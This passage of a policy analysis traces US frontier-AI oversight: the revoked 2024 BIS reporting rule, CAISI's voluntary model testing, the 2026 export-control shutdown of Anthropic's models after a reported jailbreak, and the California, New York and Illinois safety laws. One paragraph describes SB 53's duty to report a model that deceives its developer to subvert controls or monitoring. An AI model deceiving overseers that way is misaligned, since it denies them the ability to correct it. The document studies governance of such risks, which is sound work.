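BIS accepted comments until 11 October 2024. Bullock reports that Anthropic wanted to report twice a year instead of quarterly and to have more time to answer questions. OpenAI asked BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security, and to use it only to make sure that safe and reliable AI remained available. Neither company objected to compulsory reporting itself.

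OpenAI's request would have limited how officials could use the reports. They could still have studied the safety of models, but they might have had difficulty using the same reports to design export controls or a licensing system.

In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that often opposes new regulation of technology, asked the bureau to adjust the rule for open-source models. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation repeated its legal objection.

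Groups concerned with AI risk supported the proposed rule, and some wanted to extend it. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* praised the reporting process. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry (2024) proposed broader quarterly reports, a confidential channel for employees and a registry of large collections of AI chips in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* also called for letting employees and outside experts report voluntarily. These groups were suggesting additions while the rule was still only a proposal, which is how supporters of the capacity argument expect a modest measure to grow.

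Bullock expected BIS to adopt an amended version soon and thought reporting requirements were "here to stay" unless the next administration scrapped the rule. BIS had taken more than ten months to write the proposal. It had only 101 days between the comment deadline and the inauguration, and it never issued a final rule.

Even a rule finished on time might not have survived. Congress can cancel recent federal rules by simple majority votes if the president agrees, and a rule completed in the autumn of 2024 would have been recent enough for the new Republican majority to cancel.

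### The revocation and what happened to the data

Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148, which also cancelled dozens of other Biden administration actions. He could do this immediately, without the public process that has slowed the EPA's attempt to end most greenhouse gas reporting.

Revoking an executive order does not automatically undo what agencies have done under it. On 23 January 2025 Trump therefore signed a second order, Executive Order 14179, which required White House advisers and agency heads to review all policies, regulations and other actions taken under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy of maintaining American dominance in AI, or propose to do so.

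BIS had little to rescind, because it had completed its only survey and its rule was still a proposal. Winter and Bullock report that it abandoned the proposal after the revocation.

Nobody appears to have said publicly what happened to the survey answers. The revocation did not make them public, because the Defense Production Act keeps them confidential. BIS may still have them, but companies' plans from early 2024 would now be of little use for judging current models. The officials' experience would probably be more valuable, but only if they still work on AI at BIS.

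The revocation also left section 705 unchanged, since that legal power did not depend on Biden's order. Any administration can order another survey as long as Congress keeps the section in force. The United States did lose the instruction to collect this information and the start of a routine for doing so.

### What survived

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, two days after Biden signed the order. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their new models before and after release (THE Journal, *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for AI, Cloud Providers*, 2024).

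Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. He made it the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing and told it to focus on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. This focus is narrower than the institute's original mission but still covers several of the dangers in section 4.2. Winter and Bullock report that CAISI's British counterpart shares test results with it and that the two sometimes test models together before release.

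CAISI provides state capacity, since its staff examine models directly instead of relying on companies' descriptions. But the agreements were voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that they did not include every frontier developer or require anyone to publish the results. The government kept its testing organisation but stopped using section 705 surveys, which are compulsory for every company that receives one.

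The threshold of 10²⁶ operations also remained in use after the order was revoked. BIS used it again in January 2025 in an export-control rule on the weights of advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce that rule, but by then state legislators were using the same figure in their own bills. A legislature can copy a number without data or trained staff, so the threshold's continued use is evidence that a first measure can become a template, but only weak evidence of lasting capacity.

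### Four explanations for the quick repeal

Trump could end the reporting duty in a day because it rested on an executive order, but that does not explain why he wanted to end it. Mehra describes two AI orders from Trump's first term, one on research and the other on the government's own use of AI. Biden revoked neither. Trump's administration likewise kept the AI Safety Institute, which had no statute of its own. An executive measure can therefore survive a change of party if the new president sees a use for it or has no reason to object.

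Opponents used the order's disputed legal basis against it from the start. Six weeks after Biden signed the order, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of a House committee, called his use of the Defense Production Act inconsistent and concerning (Axios, *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI*, 2023). In March 2024, Representative Nancy Mace held a hearing on "White House overreach" and warned that the order set a dangerous precedent (House Oversight Committee, *Mace Opens Second Hearing on White House Overreach on AI*, 2024). Another Republican asked whether Congress would be better suited to regulate AI, and one witness, the libertarian writer Adam Thierer, agreed that it would (House Oversight Committee, *Hearing Wrap Up*).

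These objections probably made the reporting duty easier to attack, but they did not end it. No company sued, and Trump presented the revocation as removing barriers to innovation. If legality had been the main concern, his administration could have asked Congress to authorise the reports or invited companies to keep reporting voluntarily.

The order's partisan association explains more of the evidence. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the whole order, calling it a source of "Radical Leftwing ideas". The reporting duty was a small part of an order that also covered discrimination and workers' rights, so Trump could keep his promise without considering the reports separately. Combining measures for different groups can broaden support for an executive order, but a new president who dislikes one part may cancel them all.

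Trump's administration later adopted some ideas similar to those in Biden's order. In December 2025, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard that would override conflicting state laws. In June 2026, Trump signed an order seeking voluntary access to new models before release, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some of the tasks in that order resemble those in Biden's. This fits the partisan explanation, but the models had also changed. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed officials in Washington. Those officials may have reconsidered the danger without changing their opinion of Biden's approach.

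The fourth explanation is that nobody stood to lose much from the repeal. Winter and Bullock emphasise that AI companies did not object to the basic idea of the reports. This is good evidence that the duty was not too burdensome, although it comes from only a few companies that had already promised to share similar information voluntarily. But it is weak evidence of political support, because a company that finds a rule easy to follow usually won't mind losing it, and no company appears to have campaigned to save this one.

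Developers would have known that their competitors had to report too, but the answers were confidential, so a careful company could not use its own to impress customers or investors. No data had been published, so researchers and journalists lost none when the requirements were revoked. The greenhouse gas programme, which publishes its figures, has had more defenders.

Companies actively supported the AI Safety Institute. In October 2024, more than 60 companies, universities and non-profit groups, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to make it permanent. Congress did not, but the new administration knew that the industry valued the institute. Developers have more reason to support a government laboratory, which offers technical expertise and some reassurance before a release, than a reporting requirement, which mostly creates paperwork.

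### How far one case can settle the matter

These explanations are hard to separate because all four applied to the reporting duty at once. The AI Safety Institute's survival rules out the simplest version of the first, that every executive measure disappears with the president who created it. But the institute was also voluntary, popular with companies and less criticized on legal grounds, and the comparison cannot show which of these differences saved it. A better test would be a compulsory reporting duty with the same content but a firm basis in statute.

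The case also provides little evidence about how much capacity regular reporting would have built. BIS never received a second round of answers, and outsiders cannot tell whether it used the first. The requirement ended before officials had much chance to show that it was useful, which would have been their best argument for keeping it.

There is no clear sign that the order displaced a stronger law. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published an outline for licensing advanced AI models in September 2023, a month before Biden signed the order, but Congress never voted on such a system. The order may have made legislation seem less urgent, but if it had been the main obstacle, revoking it should have helped supporters of a stronger law. Congress has still not passed even a reporting requirement for frontier developers. This is only weak evidence against lock-in, because the election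 that led to the order's revocation also gave control of Congress to a party more sceptical of AI regulation.

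## How the US federal government acted in 2026 without a reporting law

By 2026 the most capable AI models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities well enough to alarm officials in Washington, but no federal law required their developers to report anything. The Trump administration instead tested models by agreement with developers, invited companies to share new models under an executive order, and in June used export controls, which took two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide. These events give some idea of what a government can still do without a reporting law and what it lacks.

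### Testing by agreement

In May 2026 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI that let it examine their models before public release. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counts these five as all the major American frontier labs, although Meta is not among them. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models.

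NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and that experts from other agencies could join the tests.

But the agreements remained voluntary, and CAISI had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic equity to take the job. The administration pushed him out after four days, and Tom's Hardware cites reports that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after a dispute over the use of its models in autonomous weapons. Winter and Bullock worry mainly that the government pays too little to attract AI experts, but this case suggests that political disputes can also keep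 them out.

### The order of 2 June

Trump was due to sign an executive order on frontier models in late May, with AI executives invited to watch. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that he cancelled the ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, his former AI adviser, lobbied against the draft. On 2 June he signed a similar order, which cut the government's maximum time with a new model from 90 days to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

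Section 3 of the order, which the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out in full, works as follows:

1. Agencies develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides.
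3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Under the text, the 30 days end when the first outside partners get the model, so the government may have it more than 30 days before the public does. Press reports often describe the period as ending at public release instead.

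The section also says that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. But this clause limits only that section, and section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, a distinction that became important ten days later.

The order differs a good deal from the reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024.

| | BIS proposal, 2024 | Order of June 2026 |
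|---|---|---|
| Compulsory? | Yes | No |
| Which models? | Those above a published compute threshold | Those above a classified threshold of cyber capability |
| When do officials hear? | Up to six months before a training run | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| What do they get? | Written answers about training, security and test results | Access to the model |

Officials can learn more from access to a model than from written answers. The order also bases its threshold on what a model can do rather than how much computation went into it, so small, efficient models can still meet it. But the order gives the government no warning of what companies plan to train, and the threshold covers only cyber capabilities, although CAISI separately tests for help with biological and chemical weapons. State legislators also can't use the threshold as a template, as they did with 10²⁶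 operations, because it is secret.

Lennett quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who said the order did almost nothing to protect Americans, and Adam Thierer, who said it was a fiction that the order was voluntary. Events in June partly supported Thierer's view.

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

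In 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The rule applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Associated Press report *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (ABC News, 2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes them as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

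The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Amazon researchers had reported a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House, and insisted that the letter was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this was CAISI's job. No other department had reviewed the letter, and Kessler said no such review was required.

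On the evening of the shutdown, Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique was narrow and had exposed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also argued that no company can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop every new release in the industry. It said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

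Later tests strengthened this case, although Anthropic ran them itself. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that every model Anthropic tested could write code that exploited one of them, as the Amazon researchers had got Fable to do. The paper says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, it is unclear which CAISI assessment Kessler meant. Officials have not published any CAISI assessment, so outsiders cannot check either account.

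### Was access to a model an export?

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS had long used for ordinary goods to tell one company privately that it needed a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for it. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

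Both grounds are open to challenge. The regulation concerns certain countries, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. More fundamentally, someone who uses Fable over the internet sends it text and gets text back, but never receives the model. BIS had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown adds that a bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS did not already have it.

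If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the export rules treat this as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether a chat with a model could count as such a release. The government's best argument would be that a user can extract some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. But the same rules exempt compiled software, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct source code from it. The essay concludes that the directive's legal backing was "novel and uncertain".

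An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the court may have no live dispute to decide.

### The terms of return

Access returned in two stages. On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", which the company described as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter also exempted the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. It left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place (Fortune, 2026), and the Pentagon and the NSA still had to approve that model's return, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

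In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter against the technique in the Amazon report, which also blocked more harmless requests. It published four commitments to the government:

- early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
- prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research
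- help with a shared voluntary standard for all frontier developers

The second of these is close to a reporting duty. It is broader than Article 73 of the EU's AI Act in one respect, because Anthropic would report a serious jailbreak before anyone had used it to do harm. But it is one company's promise, and future managers can drop it.

The directive affected other developers too. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it did not want this to become "the long-term default". After 12 June, the voluntary framework was also backed by a threat. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next lab to come forward voluntarily, he answered that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models if they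 ignored the order's process.

### A framework that nobody published

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete. The next day the administration presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, and those present agreed to the arrangement, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. The June order classified the capability threshold but not the framework, yet the White House was still keeping the framework private on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

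The known details of the framework come from people familiar with the discussions. It reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but Nolan's source said neither condition was clearly defined. Companies should submit a version that is nearly ready to launch. During the review, they would keep it in a secure environment and limit their own employees' access, which would be one of the few attempts anywhere to control how a developer uses an unreleased model internally.

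Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to fall outside the framework. Nolan notes that this excludes the Chinese models that most worry US officials. Some American developers of open models also fear that customers will prefer products that look government-approved.

CAISI had tested more than 40 models, but its role under the order is uncertain. The order put the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge, and required them only to consult the Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs. BGR notes that the May draft had left the Commerce Secretary out of the consultation. A mixed group of officials will reportedly carry out the reviews. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way, in which case CAISI's experience would still be useful. Representative Lori Trahan, who sponsors a bill on the subject, objected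 to placing oversight inside the national security apparatus.

Secrecy could also make the framework less likely to last. Outsiders have little reason to defend a document they have never seen, and since this president began the framework quietly, a future president could quietly end it.

### The September accord and the FTC

At the end of September the administration added a second voluntary arrangement. Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for safety, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies promised outside audits without a reporting law to build on, but the accord is voluntary, so an auditor who finds a problem can't be sure that anyone has the power to correct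 it.

A day later, an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed an industry-wide investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The FTC can compel companies to produce documents under general powers that long predate modern AI. It may therefore obtain much of the information a reporting law would have supplied, though in a single investigation and for its own legal purposes.

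### Did existing powers make a reporting law unnecessary?

After Anthropic held back the first Mythos model in April, CSIS observed that no authority could have forced it to. In June, the Commerce Department stopped access to the model's successors within hours, using a law that doesn't specifically mention frontier models. This counts against the claim that governments need new laws before they can act on dangerous models. It is conversion on a large scale, but officials converted a broad power to control exports rather than a modest reporting law. If general powers can do this, reporting laws matter less than the capacity argument claims.

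The power was seriously limited, however. The directive restricted access only for foreign nationals, and Americans lost access too only because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. A developer that verified nationality could have kept serving American users, including any who wanted to attack a power station. Since June companies have had a strong reason to build such checks, so the next directive may achieve less. The directive also came three days after release, which was soon enough for a model on Anthropic's own servers, but nobody can recall a model whose weights are already on thousands of private computers.

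The government also has to learn of a danger before it can use any of its powers. Amazon, a business partner of Anthropic's, happened to run a test, and the findings happened to reach officials. A reporting duty would make the government less dependent on luck for such information, provided that the duty covered jailbreaks as well as actual harm. It could also protect those who report. A company that saw what happened to Fable might hesitate to tell the government about a flaw in its own model or a partner's, and Kolt and colleagues want to solve this problem with legal safe harbours.

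Another interpretation is that the government acted bluntly in June because it lacked agreed information and procedures. On this view, with a reporting law, officials would have known how serious the jailbreak was and could have asked for a fix instead of cutting off every foreign user. The directive does look blunt. The letter gave no technical reasons, and Anthropic says governments and developers had no common standard for judging a jailbreak's severity. Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

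The government already had plenty of information about Anthropic, which had worked with it on pre-release testing for nearly two years. In the weeks before the launch, US officials had helped to test Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic had discussed the June order with several departments. CAISI had also assessed enough models from other developers that it could probably have checked whether those models found the same vulnerabilities. Quarterly reports of the kind BIS proposed in 2024 therefore probably would not have changed the decision.

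The lack of procedure is a better explanation. CAISI and BIS are both part of the Commerce Department, yet nothing required BIS to show that a test result justified a restriction, consult other agencies, or give the company a chance to fix the fault first. Congress could require those steps by law, and a reporting duty would then supply evidence for a decision that BIS had to justify. If the law had only required reports, Commerce could still have sent the same letter.

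Politics may also have influenced the decision. The administration had been in open conflict with Anthropic since March, and better data would not have settled that dispute. Nobody has shown that the dispute affected the directive, and OpenAI also had to limit a release that month. But without published criteria, there is no way to tell whether the government ordered Anthropic and only asked OpenAI because the risks differed.

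## How the first frontier AI laws were copied, strengthened and threatened with replacement

While the federal government dealt with frontier models through agreements and export controls, three states passed laws about them. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York enacted its RAISE Act that December and rewrote it a few months later, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Since June 2026, members of Congress have been working on bills that could replace all three.

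### SB 1047 and the veto

California first tried to pass a much stronger law. SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, put duties on developers, operators of large computing clusters and auditors. The bill required developers to be able to completely shut down a dangerous model and close copies of it, and required cluster operators to know who their customers were. Experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

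An early version of the bill from April, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would also have built a good deal of state capacity by creating a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. The division would have reviewed developers' annual certifications, published summaries of its findings and charged fees to help pay for the work. Legislators removed the division before the final vote.

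Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote that it could give the public a "false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics also complained that the bill had no way to add other measures to its threshold as the technology changed.

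A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models and imposes most of its duties only on companies with high revenue. His stated objection to SB 1047 therefore can't fully explain his veto. SB 53 requires far less of developers, and the industry had fought SB 1047 hard, so how much SB 1047 required probably mattered more than which developers it covered.

SB 1047 suggests how a stronger first law would have fared. Both houses of the legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53 came too late to displace SB 1047 and, if anything, was influenced by it. The Carnegie Endowment reports that later state bills moved towards transparency and away from liability, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047. The lock-in argument is about weak laws that pass, but the defeat of a strong bill can also shape later bills.

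Legislators remained interested in regulating AI after the defeat, however. Wiener introduced SB 53 the next year, and the state Senate passed an early version by 37 votes to none.

### How SB 53 became narrow

Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of its models. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office.

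Earlier versions of the bill went further. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) preserves one that would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. An official analysis from September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lists the changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns". Among other things, they:

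- deleted the audits
- raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million
- took away the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers
- limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million

Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill. Three others, including the state Chamber of Commerce, would accept it only with further changes. The committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Anthropic and a large coalition of civil society, labour and AI safety groups supported the bill.

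Some of these concessions make the law harder to build on. The Attorney General would have been able to update the definitions without a vote of the legislature. Now the Department of Technology will assess them each year and can only recommend changes. The narrower definition of an incident also excludes most near misses. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer has to report the theft only if it leads to death or injury.

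One important exception requires a developer to report a model that deceives it in order to subvert its controls or monitoring, even if nobody has been hurt. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. This is close to the early warning that Kolt and colleagues wanted, which neither Article 73 of the EU's AI Act nor most of SB 53's other categories provide.

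The cuts came from the bargaining that got the bill passed, not from path dependence, because there was no earlier frontier law for California to copy. The legislators also wrote in the law's findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be needed.

### The five texts side by side

The table compares the three states' laws with SB 1047 and with the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it.

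| Text | Who has duties | What counts as a catastrophe | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Developers, cluster operators, auditors | Includes mass casualties or $500 million in damage | 72 hours | Yes |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | Developers | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | 72 hours | No, but developers review their own safety plans yearly |
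| SB 53, September 2025 | Developers | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | No, but large developers disclose any outside evaluators' role |
| RAISE Act as amended, 2026 | Developers | As in SB 53 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | As in SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | Developers, auditors | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | Yes, every year |

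Every later law in the table adopts SB 53's definition of a catastrophe, but some set a different reporting deadline and some require audits.

### New York's rewritten law

New York is the best available test of the lock-in argument, because its legislature passed a stronger bill three months before SB 53 became law. Besides requiring disclosure, that version of the RAISE Act prohibited developers from releasing a model that they themselves judged to create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to MultiState's *New York's AI safety bill faces uncertain fate*. The Attorney General could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

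Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but only on the understanding that the legislature would then amend it. New York governors can make such deals, and Berman and Oberfield (2025) write in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that Hochul has actively used them as an alternative to a veto. Her approval memorandum set out the negotiated terms, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Legislators introduced the amendments in January, the day before their new session began.

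The amendments replaced the entire article. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that much of the new text came from California. Some passages are almost word for word the same. SB 53's findings end with a 40-word sentence about transparency and the care developers should take, and the version published by the New York State Senate repeats it with one word changed, from "but" to "and".

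| Clause | As passed, June 2025 | As amended, 2026 | Compared with SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs, plus some models distilled from larger ones | More than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for developers above $500 million in revenue | Copied |
| Size of a catastrophe | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | More than 50, or over $1 billion | Copied, and wider than before |
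| Loss of control over a model | Not included | Included | Copied, and wider than before |
| Release of dangerous models | Prohibited | No prohibition | SB 53 never had one |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Higher for repeat violations |
| Ordinary incident deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | Stricter than 15 days |
| Main state body | Attorney General | New office in the Department of Financial Services | New York's own |

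Hochul announced the new penalties along with the deal, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that enforcement will not begin until January 2027. New York also dropped whistleblower protections, which SB 53 includes.

Overall the law became weaker. It lost its only prohibition and most of its financial penalties, and because it no longer includes distilled models, a small but capable model may not be covered. CSIS thinks legislators had a sensible reason to drop that clause, since naming one technique would not catch models made efficient by another. They did not replace it with a broader rule.

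SB 53 may have caused this, but industry opposition is another possible explanation. Fierce resistance had already forced legislators to drop outside evaluations from an early version of the bill. President Trump had also just signed his December order, which threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband funding over their AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) named the New York and California laws as possible prime targets.

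But these pressures explain only why the law became weaker, and not why it came to resemble SB 53 so closely. Another Democratic governor had already signed SB 53, and the same companies already had to follow it, so it was an easy standard for New York to settle on. SB 53 probably determined how far New York weakened its law, although it may not have caused the weakening.

SB 53 may have saved the RAISE Act. A governor who disliked the original bill and had no model for a lighter one might have vetoed it, as Newsom did with SB 1047. Copying SB 53 also improved New York's law by lowering the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe and adding loss of control to the list of risks.

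New York also ended up with more state capacity than California. Pozza, Scott and White report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules. California's legislators had removed a similar power from their Attorney General. If the office uses this power well, New York could add detail to the law's duties without another legislative vote. The state gave up strict rules and gained an agency, roughly the exchange that supporters of the capacity argument recommend.

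### Illinois restores the audits

KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) describes the Illinois law as based on California's and New York's, with additional requirements. The most important is an annual independent audit. California had planned to require such audits from 2030 but dropped the requirement less than a year before Illinois adopted it.

This counts against a strict version of the lock-in argument. The template seems to have made the addition easier, because Illinois legislators could copy most of the law from other states and focus on defending one new clause. This is layering, with the new layer added by a different legislature.

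The law grew stricter as it spread between states, but this is weaker support for the capacity argument, which predicts that a law grows stricter because officials learn from running it. California's Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first summary of incidents until 2027, and no agency had yet shown what the reports were useful for, so Illinois legislators had no such record to draw on. They had other reasons to act, including the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model that spring.

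One strict state may still affect the whole country. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere they operate, and suggests the three states' laws could become a de facto national standard. A developer is unlikely to write a separate safety framework for Illinois, so an audit there could expose faults in a document it also publishes in California. A Michigan bill would also require outside evaluation, but it is at an early stage and CSIS warns that the requirement may be dropped. Massachusetts is considering a bill much closer to SB 53.

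The Illinois audits have some of the same limits as the template, SB 53. They can catch a developer that ignores its own safety plan, but SB 53 doesn't set a particular standard for what the plan must achieve. If auditors check only whether a company followed its plan, a company with a vague plan will pass easily.

In September 2026, California turned to the auditors themselves with two bills. AB 1405 provides for a state registry of AI auditors, and SB 813 provides for state-recognised private organisations that verify the safety of AI systems. The bills could be useful preparation for future audit requirements, because a duty to hire an auditor achieves little when there are hardly any auditors. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, for example, lets a company skip outside evaluation if it cannot find adequate experts.

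But SB 53 does not require audits, so the registry is of little use for catastrophic risk yet. It will give California's legislators a list of auditors to start from if they restore the audit requirement they deleted in 2025, but otherwise that capacity will go unused.

### How a minimum becomes a maximum

Illinois could add audits because no federal law prevented it. Congress can override state law by setting either a floor, a national minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more. If Congress copied SB 53's duties and made them a ceiling, no state could demand more than the modest compromise California reached in 2025.

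SB 53 already does this on a small scale by barring Californian cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. But the Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as California's, and companies that meet that standard then count as complying with the state's rules on incidents.

The Trump administration has wanted a federal ceiling on state AI laws from the beginning. After the Senate dropped a proposed ten-year moratorium on those laws in July 2025, Trump suggested attaching similar language to the annual defence bill (Duffy, 2025, *Trump renews effort to block states from regulating AI*). His December executive order set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. But the order cannot itself override a state law, so the administration needs either a court ruling or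 an act of Congress.

State officials of both parties have resisted. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, called the effort "federal government overreach" and a subsidy to big technology companies. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the December order, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia opposed federal action, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

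### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would stop states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI, and general laws, such as those on consumer protection, would still apply.

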